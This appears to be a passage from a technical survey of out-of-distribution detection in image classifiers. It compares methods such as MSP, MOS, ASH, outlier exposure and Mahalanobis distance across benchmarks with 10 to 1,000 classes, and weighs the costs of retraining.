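The AUROC needn't be 50% where the gap between the average scores is zero, because it depends on how inputs rank and not on their averages. Suppose every known input scores 1, while 99 of 100 unknown inputs score 0.5 and the last scores 50.5. Both averages are 1, but the AUROC is 99%. Taking the logarithm of every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, yet in the Gaussian model with $a=4$ it would move the point where the averages meet from 56 classes to between 20 and 30.

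Morteza and Li's simulation also shows that the shrinking gap doesn't explain why detection gets harder. They set $a=10$ and $d=512$ and increased the number of classes from 10 to 100. FPR95 rose, but at that distance the gap shrinks by only about one part in a billion.

A better explanation is chance. Random variation moves an unknown input towards some class centres and away from others, and the more centres there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. The average squared distance from an unknown input to its nearest centre exceeds that from a known input to its own centre by about

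$$a^2 - 2a\,m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal values. It is 1.54 for 10 classes and 2.51 for 100, so the difference falls from about 69 to 50. Each squared distance varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 32. From these figures, FPR95 should be about a third with 10 classes and just over half with 100. Detection does get harder in this model, then, but the gap in average scores doesn't show why.

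The equal spacing of classes has some basis in real classifiers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a pattern called neural collapse, in which the features of a well-trained classifier gather tightly around their class averages and those averages spread out evenly. The assumption that an unknown input is equally far from every class is less realistic. An unfamiliar animal is close to a few known animals and far from all the tools, so adding 500 tool classes should hardly affect its detection.

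Results from real networks show the trend that the model predicts. Morteza and Li measured an average FPR95 for GEM of 37.2% with a CIFAR-10 network and 57.0% with a CIFAR-100 network, using the same architecture and the same six OOD sets. For MSP, the figures were 51.0% and 80.4%. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so this comparison resembles Huang and Li's second design, in which each class has fewer images as the number of classes grows.

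### Grouping related classes

If similar classes cause much of the difficulty, a detector might do better by first identifying the broad category of an image. Huang and Li's MOS (Minimum Others Score) divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into eight groups: animals, artefacts, plants, fungi, geological formations, natural objects, people and miscellaneous. Each group has its own softmax over its classes and an extra "others" option.

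During training, a picture of a beagle has the label "beagle" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all the groups. Every image therefore serves as an outlier for the groups it doesn't belong to, and the method needs no outside data. To classify an image, the network picks the class with the highest probability within any group. The OOD score uses the lowest "others" probability:

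$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{g}\; p^{(g)}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

Suppose the animal group gives a dog 49% for one breed, 49% for another and 2% for "others". MSP would be only about 50%, but the MOS score is −0.02, close to its maximum of zero. An unknown object that gets at least 80% for "others" in every group has a score of −0.8 or lower. Confusion between classes in the same group therefore doesn't lower the MOS score, and this kind of confusion should increase most as similar classes are added.

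In the sweep with 700 images per class, going from 50 to 1,000 classes raised FPR95 on iNaturalist by 4.8 points for MOS and 42.3 points for MSP. MOS helped less on harder tests. With 35,000 images in total, FPR95 on Places rose by 38.7 points for MOS and 73.5 points for MSP, from 14.5% to 88.0%.

On the full ImageNet-1K, MOS had an average FPR95 of 40.0%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score and 54.3% for KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. Its ID accuracy was 75.16%, almost the same as the 75.20% of an ordinary softmax. But on Textures, MOS had an FPR95 of 60.4%, worse than KL matching (49.7%) and Mahalanobis distance (52.2%).

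The choice of groups greatly affects detection. Huang and Li compared grouping classes by ImageNet's taxonomy, by clustering their features, and at random. The next table gives the average FPR95 for each method. MSP averaged 77.0% on the same tests.

| Number of groups | Taxonomy | Clustered features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| 36 | 42.3% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
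| 225 | 67.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| 789 | 81.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

With 789 groups, most groups contain a single class, so related classes are separate again and MOS does worse than MSP. This supports the idea that grouping similar classes helps. But eight random groups still beat MSP by about nine points, so some of the gain must come from the "others" option itself. Someone without a taxonomy could cluster the features instead, but can expect a smaller improvement.

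### Why a later benchmark disagrees

When Zhang and colleagues tested MOS on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD 1.5, it did worse than MSP. MOS had an AUROC of 72.85% on near-OOD data and 82.75% on far-OOD data, compared with 76.02% and 85.23% for MSP on an ordinary network. In Huang and Li's tests, MOS had done better, with 90.1% against 79.3% for MSP.

One difference is that Huang and Li used a ResNetv2-101 with images 480 pixels wide, while Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50. Huang and Li also kept the network's features fixed in their main experiments. Zhang and colleagues generally used a method's official weights where possible and otherwise fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs. Their MOS network had an ID accuracy of 72.81%, compared with 76.18% for the ordinary one. Huang and Li saw almost no loss of accuracy, so the MOS training in OpenOOD may have gone less well. Huang and Li also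 found that retraining more layers could harm detection, though MOS still beat MSP in all their versions.

The test sets differ too. Huang and Li chose their outliers by hand, and apart from Textures, each set contained either only plants or mostly natural scenes. Most ImageNet classes are animals or artefacts, so few of the outliers resembled members of the largest groups. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain many objects and animals similar to the known ones, and MOS had not been tested on such outliers before.

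Unknown animals are hard for MOS to detect because the "others" option in the animal group is trained only on things that aren't animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar problem with an extra "unknown" class. A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This doesn't explain everything, because MOS did very well on unfamiliar plants even though "plant" is one of its groups. ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes, which may have made that group easier to separate from other plants.

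The change of test sets can't explain the whole conflict, because both evaluations include iNaturalist and Textures. In Huang and Li's tests, MOS had AUROCs of 98.2% on iNaturalist and 81.2% on Textures. If it had matched those results in OpenOOD, its average of 82.75% would mean an AUROC of only 69% on OpenImage-O, the third far-OOD set. This seems too low for an easy test set, so the network or its training probably matters as well.

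OpenOOD's other benchmarks don't show a steady improvement in MOS relative to MSP as the number of classes grows.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Near-OOD AUROC of MSP | Near-OOD AUROC of MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.0% | 72.9% |

MSP scored 7.3 points lower on ImageNet-1K than on ImageNet-200, which has the same OOD sets, while MOS scored 3.0 points higher. This agrees with Huang and Li's claim that MOS works better with more classes, but the benchmarks use different networks (a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200), and MOS scored lower than MSP on both.

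MOS has a clear advantage when known images change style. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.9% on the standard ImageNet-1K test to 66.2% on OpenOOD's full-spectrum version, which includes such images. This was the smallest drop that Zhang and colleagues found, while MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A sketch of a dog may still look like an animal even if its breed is unclear, which would explain why detection with the group score worsens less. MOS may be better than MSP for a system that has to accept such images, even though it is weaker on the standard test.

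Huang and Li's main result, that MSP gets much worse with more classes, doesn't depend on whether MOS is a good remedy. Their sweep still seems to be the best controlled evidence on the question. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's newer benchmark covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a variant of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the images change along with the number of classes. The ranking of detectors in that benchmark correlated with how the features were arranged, at between 0.37 and 0.70. The number of classes could therefore affect detection partly by changing that arrangement, but comparing different datasets can't separate the two.

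### Two classes or three

Adding a class doesn't always make detection harder. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors on classifiers that read brain signals from scalp electrodes and identify which movement a person is making or imagining. Such a classifier might control a cursor or a prosthesis, and it should ignore signals from movements it hasn't learned. Each of the three datasets has four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and rest. The researchers held out one class as unknown and trained the classifiers on two or three of the others.

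| Dataset | People | Detectors significantly better with two classes | Detectors significantly better with three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | None | None |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | Energy score | None |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | None | Energy score, deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions from one network, with random units switched off each time. The energy score changed significantly in opposite directions on two of the datasets. Many of the detectors also performed close to chance. With three known classes, the median AUROCs ranged from 46% to 74%, so a clear effect would be hard to see.

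Adding a third class also increases the number of training examples by half, so the comparison has the same problem as Huang and Li's first design. The extra data might explain the improvement on Stieger2021, although the same increase didn't help on the other two datasets. Mulder and colleagues also found that most detectors worked better for people whose known movements the classifier identified more accurately. Whether a new class helps may therefore depend on how well the network can learn it.

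Having very few classes may itself be a disadvantage. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) measured the effective rank of a network's features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but their effective rank was 5.2 after training on six classes of colon images and 6.2 after training on seven classes of fashion images. A classifier that only separates left-hand from right-hand movements could need just one direction, and a foot movement might fall anywhere along it. Adding a third class could make the network learn a second direction that also helps to reveal unknown movements. Networks trained on varied pictures of rocks and of rubbish had many more directions than classes, so the effect isn't universal.

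## How does each family perform from 10 classes to 1,000?

Huang and Li's sweep measured MSP's performance as the number of classes grew, but it left out most other methods. OpenOOD 1.5 compares all three families on benchmarks with 10 to 1,000 known classes. The table below shows seven of its methods, with near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC in each cell, in percent. The results date from 2023, so they don't include newer methods such as RankOOD and AOE.

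| Method | Family | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Post-hoc | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Post-hoc | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | Post-hoc | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Post-hoc | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
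| LogitNorm | Confidence enhancement | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 74.6 / 91.5 |
| Rotation prediction | Confidence enhancement | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 92.6 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
| OE | Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | No result |

Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs on the first three benchmarks but used a single network per method on ImageNet-1K. OE has no result on ImageNet-1K because the benchmark provides no training outliers. Zhang and colleagues add that no method trained on collected outliers had yet shown success there.

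### Where retraining stops leading

The three retrained networks beat all four post-hoc detectors in the table on CIFAR-10, but ASH beats both retrained networks on ImageNet-1K. The next table compares the best post-hoc detector in the whole benchmark with the best confidence-enhancement method.

| Benchmark | Best post-hoc, near | Best confidence enhancement, near | Best post-hoc, far | Best confidence enhancement, far |
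|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | k-nearest neighbours, 90.6% | Rotation prediction, 92.7% | ViM, 93.5% | LogitNorm, 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit, 81.1% | MOS, 80.4% | Relative Mahalanobis, 82.9% | Rotation prediction, 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP with a fitted temperature, 83.7% | LogitNorm, 82.7% | ASH, 93.9% | LogitNorm, 93.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH, 78.2% | Rotation prediction, 76.5% | ASH, 95.7% | CIDER, 92.2% |

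ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual directions. With 10 classes, confidence enhancement leads post-hoc detectors by 2.0 points on near-OOD data and 3.3 on far-OOD data. With 1,000 classes, it trails them by 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, post-hoc detectors are slightly ahead on near-OOD data and well behind on far-OOD data.

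The ImageNet-1K benchmark has results for 19 post-hoc detectors and only seven confidence-enhancement methods, so the post-hoc family has more chances to produce the best result. But its lead doesn't depend on ASH alone, since five post-hoc detectors beat the best confidence-enhancement method on near-OOD data and three do so on far-OOD data.

Retraining still improves far-OOD detection with 1,000 classes when the score stays the same. LogitNorm networks are scored with MSP, so comparing them with ordinary networks scored the same way mostly isolates the effect of training. On far-OOD data, LogitNorm gains 6.0 points with 10 classes and 6.3 with 1,000. ASH gains 10.5 points over MSP on the same ImageNet-1K data without retraining. On near-OOD data, LogitNorm does slightly worse than MSP on every benchmark except CIFAR-10.

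The ImageNet-1K results may also understate what retraining can do. Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks from scratch for 100 epochs but fine-tuned some of the ImageNet-1K networks instead. They suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training.

ASH performs better on ImageNet-1K when the network is trained with AugMix rather than an ordinary recipe. Its near-OOD AUROC rises to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. The same network reaches only 77.5% with MSP as the score, so this result needs both the augmentation and the post-hoc detector. With 200 classes, AugMix adds just 0.5 points to ASH's near-OOD AUROC, and another augmentation, RegMixup, lowers it by 3.0.

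### Detectors that change places

ASH improves relative to MSP at every step from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K. Its near-OOD AUROC is 12.8 points below MSP's with 10 classes, 2.1 below with 100, 1.0 below with 200 and 2.2 above with 1,000. GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient, improves even more, with its far-OOD AUROC rising from 57.6% on CIFAR-10, not far above chance, to 90.3% on ImageNet-1K.

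ASH also does poorly on CIFAR-10 with networks other than OpenOOD's. Wang and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found that adding ASH to the maximum logit lowered the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 94.4% to 89.3%. OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, yet ASH is near the bottom on CIFAR-10 and has the best post-hoc far-OOD result on ImageNet-200, so network width doesn't explain the difference. ASH relies on known inputs spreading their activation over many units, and a network with only ten classes may not produce that pattern.

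Plain Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, falls from 84.2% on near-OOD data with 10 classes to 55.4% with 1,000. The relative version scores 5.6 points higher than the plain one with 10 classes and more than 20 points higher on each of the other three benchmarks. It reaches 77.0% on ImageNet-1K, close to ASH, so the plain version's poor results are not a reason to avoid distance scores with many classes.

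On near-OOD data, OE beats MSP by 6.8 points with 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 8.0 with 100 (CIFAR-100) and 1.5 with 200 (ImageNet-200). On far-OOD data, it beats MSP by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100 but trails it by 1.1 on ImageNet-200. The other three methods that trained on collected outliers also did worse than MSP there.

The choice of outliers may explain much of this decline. OE's large near-OOD lead on CIFAR-100 came from its results on Tiny ImageNet, which shares a source with the training outliers. On ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes, so they come from the same collection as the known images. A network can't separate outliers from known images by recognising the look of an ImageNet photograph. It has to learn something about the classes, which is harder regardless of how many classes there are.

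### What else changes between the benchmarks

MSP's near-OOD AUROC is three points higher with 200 classes than with 100, and its far-OOD AUROC is more than 12 points higher. Adding classes should make MSP do worse, so the number of classes does not seem to be the main influence on its performance.

The benchmarks differ in many other ways. CIFAR images are tiny, and there are 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10, 500 in CIFAR-100 and roughly 1,200 in ImageNet. The CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks also use different OOD sets. ID accuracy is highest on CIFAR-10 (95.1%), followed by ImageNet-200 (86.4%), CIFAR-100 (77.3%) and ImageNet-1K (76.2%), and MSP's near-OOD AUROC follows the same order. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a relationship, but some connection is expected because MSP tends to give low scores to ID images that the network misclassifies.

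ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K allow a better comparison because they share their OOD sets. Near-OOD AUROC is lower on ImageNet-1K for all six methods with results on both, by 4.2 points (ASH) to 10.5 points (nearest neighbours). Far-OOD AUROC is lower for five of the six and 1.8 points higher for ASH. But the network's size and training recipe also differ between the two, so Huang and Li's controlled sweep is better evidence that adding classes makes detection harder. The OpenOOD results are more useful for choosing a method when the problem resembles one of its benchmarks.

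### Early evidence with 500 classes

Doubts about outlier exposure with many classes predate OpenOOD. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18s on 500 ImageNet classes and tested them on the other 500 and on images from Places. Some of the networks also trained on Places images as outliers. Their loss used uniform targets for these images, as OE does, and added a term that separated outliers from known images by the length of their feature vectors.

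| Score | Training outliers | AUROC, Places images | AUROC, held-out ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| MSP | Places | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| ODIN | None | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | Places | 95.7% | 85.6% |

Training on outliers raised MSP's AUROC by 8.7 points on Places but only 1.0 point on the held-out ImageNet classes. Places is the more favourable test because its images come from the same dataset as the training outliers. Switching from MSP to ODIN gained 6.7 points on the held-out classes without retraining. Roady and colleagues had tuned the scores only on random noise.

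The reverse experiment, with 217 kinds of scene as the known classes and ImageNet photographs as training outliers, gave a similar result. MSP's AUROC rose from 60.4% to 86.0% on ImageNet photographs and from 58.9% to 60.0% on new kinds of scene.

Roady and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class, which uses no outliers. On the held-out ImageNet classes, the simplest score for these outputs had an AUROC of 69.8%, well below MSP's 78.5%. Shah later found a large benefit from yes/no outputs, but on a classifier with only five classes. With 500 classes, each output has one class of positive examples and 499 of negative ones. Roady and colleagues reweighted the loss to correct for this imbalance, but detection still got worse.

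### Does outlier exposure fail at scale?

Wang and colleagues give the most direct evidence on OE with 1,000 classes, in a study published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* (online October 2024, 2025 volume). They began with small benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and 300,000 random web images as outliers, OE raised the maximum logit's AUROC, averaged over six OOD sets, from 94.4% to 98.6%. It also helped when the known and unknown classes both came from CIFAR, but when both came from Tiny ImageNet, AUROC fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

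Outlier exposure (OE) can fail to improve average detection performance even with 100 classes. In one set of CIFAR-100 experiments, the maximum logit's average AUROC was 79.6% with OE and 79.8% with ordinary training. OE raised AUROC by about nine points each on SVHN and Textures but lowered it by more than eight on a set of resized scene photographs.

For the large-scale tests, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50s and evaluated changes of class and changes of style separately. The new classes were ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000, or kinds of bird, car and aircraft that the classifiers for those subjects had not been trained on. They divided each group into an easy and a hard half by similarity to the known classes. For changes of style, they used corrupted and artistic images of known ImageNet classes. The training outliers came from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of about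 15 million Flickr photographs. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit, with easy and hard results separated by a slash.

| Test images | No outliers | Places outliers | YFCC15M outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| New birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| New cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| New aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |
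| Corrupted images of known classes | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Artistic images of known classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Average of all ten results | 82.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |

(The averages in the last row come from the individual results. The paper prints 78.9% and 71.5% for the two OE networks, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that OE struggles at scale. The averages support this, but the number of classes seems to explain little of the difficulty. With 1,000 known classes and Places outliers, OE was slightly better than ordinary training at detecting new ImageNet classes. With the energy score, its advantage grew to 3.7 points on the easy half and 0.7 on the hard half. The largest losses with Places outliers were on birds, where there were fewer than 200 known classes. A bird classifier probably learns very little about the difference between two species from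 photographs of kitchens or beaches.

A lower AUROC on the last two tests is also a poor reason to reject OE for a system that should recognise known objects in any style. It means the detector ranks a sketch of a known dog closer to ordinary known images, which is what such a system needs.

YFCC15M was a worse source of outliers than Places on every new-class test, although it is much larger and presumably more varied. This may be because it would be difficult to remove every image of a known class from 15 million photographs, and training on the remaining ones as outliers would make the network less confident about those classes. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

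Their explanation is that OE works when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. They measured the average distance from each test outlier to its nearest neighbours among the training outliers, using normalised features. OE detected the test outliers better when this distance was smaller. A measure comparing the two distributions as a whole showed the same pattern. On the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of a test outlier were usually training outliers, but this wasn't consistently true on the large ones.

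Test sets close to the outliers might also be easier in other ways, so a correlation across datasets doesn't prove that the distance causes the difference. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that changed only the outliers. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 300,000 web images with YFCC15M lowered the average AUROC on the six OOD sets from 98.6% to 97.6%, still above ordinary training. On the tests with new classes from CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet, the average fell from 93.6% to 88.6%, below the 90.3% from ordinary training. Badly chosen outliers can therefore be worse than none, even with only 10 known classes.

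The number of classes matters indirectly, by affecting how easily someone can find suitable outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier is trained on only ten classes, so nearly any varied photo collection contains many objects outside them. With 1,000 classes, many ordinary photographs contain an object from a known class, and the outliers have to cover far more boundaries.

Newer losses still have this problem. RecOE, the November 2026 method from Shen and colleagues, needs outliers for training. Its detector also rebuilds each input's features from a small set of directions learned from the known data. If the average features of 1,000 classes spread out evenly, they span up to 999 directions, so a small set could rebuild some known classes badly. Training may reduce this difficulty because it adjusts the features as well as the directions.

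### Scores that use feature magnitude

Wang and colleagues also recommend the maximum logit and energy, which are sensitive to the length of the feature vector. Known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones.

On networks trained without outliers, most of the advantage in the large-scale tests comes from changes of style.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
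| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.2% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Corrupted images of known classes | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Artistic images of known classes | 80.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

The three scores perform almost equally well on new classes. The gap is also small on near-OOD data in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, where the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.4 points, but it grows to 4.3 points on far-OOD data. Logit magnitude therefore seems to help mainly when unknown images look quite different from the known ones. It can matter more after outlier exposure. On the network trained with YFCC15M, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised AUROC on the easy new classes from 68.4% to 79.4%.

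Wang and colleagues propose another measure, outlier-aware accuracy, which counts a decision as correct if the system accepts an image it labels correctly or rejects one it would mislabel. For example, a system gets credit for accepting a sketch of a dog that it recognises and for rejecting one that it would call a cat. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy on the ordinary network was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. The differences are tiny and give no reason to prefer the magnitude-based scores when useful predictions on restyled images matter.

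### Look-alikes inside ImageNet

By 2026, strong pretrained networks had made several of the usual ImageNet tests fairly easy. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from images in ImageNet's validation set that people had mistakenly assigned to known classes. One image of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labeled "electric ray".

Two annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images that the earlier relabelling project had left without a class. They used a description from a language model, a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of known classes that might be confused with it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree. They found a known class in 962 images and could not settle on a label for another 980. The remaining 655 images show 522 unknown classes. In 358 of these images, the object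 is a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed of dog.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight networks. The next table gives results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer with the highest ID accuracy of the eight. Each row uses the detector with the lowest FPR95 on that test set, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

| OOD test set | Images | Lowest FPR95 |
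|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

A detector that misses about 1% of the unknown plants in iNaturalist can miss almost two-thirds of the look-alikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k. That dataset's small size doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% margin of error for 655 images is less than four percentage points.

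Some of the older test sets also contain objects from the known classes, which makes the sets easier than their figures suggest. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined cleaned samples from 11 of the older sets, and the lowest FPR95 on the combined set was 12.2%. EVA02-L has another advantage on SSB-hard, whose unknown classes come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. It was trained on labelled images from that collection before its final training on the 1,000 known classes, so it may already have learned to recognise many of the "unknown" ones.

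A better network lowers FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but the rate remains high. The lowest was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. For six of the eight networks, including the ResNet-50, the best detector was a version of Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to length one. This scaling discards the magnitude that Wang and colleagues found useful, but it turns Mahalanobis distance, which was close to chance on OpenOOD's near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, into a leading detector.

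An ordinary user shouldn't expect to see this 65% error rate, because the 655 images make up only 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set and people had already mislabelled every one of them. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes. If a network has trained on pictures of barbs labelled "electric ray", its training data is partly why it accepts another barb as familiar. A cleaner training set might therefore improve the result without any change to the detector.

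Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't test networks trained on outlier images, but they did try a similar idea with text. Vision-language models compare an image with the names of classes, so a user can supply names of unknown classes without collecting any pictures of them. The score is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{s(x,c)/0.01}}{\sum_{c} e^{s(x,c)/0.01} + \sum_{m} e^{s(x,m)/0.01}}$$

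Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between an image and a name, $c$ runs over the known names and $m$ over the extra ones. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.33 to "Denison barb", and all other names contribute almost nothing. The score is nearly 100% with only the known names, and adding "Denison barb" reduces it to about 5%.

The choice of extra names made a large difference. Averaged over eight vision-language models, FPR95 was 77.8% for the best score without extra names, 74.6% with 5,000 dictionary words chosen for being unlike the known classes, and 58.6% when a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each known class. The close relatives were more useful because they described the kind of object that the detector had been accepting by mistake. Wang and colleagues likewise found that outliers help most when they resemble the unknown inputs met later.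 Generating about 20,000 names is also far easier than collecting clean photographs for as many classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of all 522 unknown classes, the average FPR95 fell to 13.8%, so most of the remaining errors came from missing names and not from the models' inability to tell the objects apart.

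## When is retraining worth its cost?

Retraining is a one-off process that requires computing time, data and new tests. Post-hoc detectors avoid most of this work, but some slow down every prediction or need to store a large set of training features.

### The price of a new network

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) timed training plus testing for each method on CIFAR-100 in *OpenOOD*, the paper that introduced the benchmark's first version. MSP took 77 seconds, Generalized ODIN 46 minutes and OE two and a quarter hours. The comparison favours post-hoc methods because their times exclude training the network being scored. For someone who has to train a classifier anyway, a method that changes training adds only the time beyond standard training, which may be close to zero for a simple change of loss.

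The computing needed for retraining matters more on large datasets. On ImageNet, CSI, VOS and NPOS all needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had. But adapting a pretrained network to a modest problem can take little computing. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a camera-trap model for British wildlife took 44 minutes and 0.19 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy.

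For many users, the harder requirement for retraining is access to the weights and training data. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface can't change its weights, and a hospital that owns the weights may not have the labelled images used to train the classifier.

A retrained network also needs new validation, even if its accuracy is unchanged. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images can be wrong on entirely different images. Replacing one with the other would then correct the errors on 5% of images and introduce errors on another 5%. If people have already approved the old classifier for a safety-critical use, they have to repeat the approval process for the new one.

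### Lost accuracy

As Zhang and colleagues write, most training methods lose less than one point of ID accuracy across their benchmarks as a whole. On CIFAR-100, however, seven of the 12 retrained methods with a reported accuracy lose more than that.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| Rotation prediction | 76.03% | 86.37% | 76.55% |
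| LogitNorm | 76.34% | 86.04% | 76.45% |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| MOS | 76.98% | 85.60% | 72.81% |
| OE | 76.84% | 85.82% | No result |
| CSI | 61.60% | No result | No result |
| UDG | 71.54% | 68.11% | No result |

UDG is an outlier-exposure method that uses clustering to pick outliers from a mixed pool of images. UDG and CSI have the largest losses, and neither improved detection. On ImageNet-200, UDG's near-OOD AUROC was 74.3%, compared with 83.3% for MSP on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, CSI's far-OOD AUROC was 66.3%, compared with 77.8% for MSP.

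How much accuracy a method loses can depend on its training outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, OE had an accuracy of only 51.4% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues had used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, which they acknowledge was not purely OOD. With the cleaned outliers of version 1.5, OE reached 76.84%. Other settings may also have changed, but one would expect accuracy to drop sharply when the loss function trains a network to be unsure about its own classes.

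Retraining can also reduce accuracy in ways that the usual test images don't reveal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared ordinary training with OE on CIFAR-10, testing both networks on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. OE lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, Zhang and colleagues found a loss of only 0.4 points. A retrained network that will encounter new cameras or bad weather therefore needs testing under those conditions before it is accepted.

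Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose retraining costs $a$ points of ID accuracy and lowers the share of unknown inputs accepted by $d$ points. If a share $q$ of inputs is unknown, and a missed unknown is $w$ times as costly as a wrong label, retraining breaks even at

$$q = \frac{a}{a + wd}$$

With a loss of one point, a gain of 10 points and equal costs, unknown inputs have to make up at least 9% of the total. If a missed unknown is ten times as costly, 1% is enough. (The formula slightly overstates the loss, because the detector will flag some of the images that the new network mislabels.)

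### Time, storage and privacy

Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little time to an ordinary prediction. Rotation prediction, ASH, nearest neighbours and CIDER were among the methods that could be slower by orders of magnitude. Rotation prediction and CIDER both require retraining, so retraining doesn't guarantee a fast detector.

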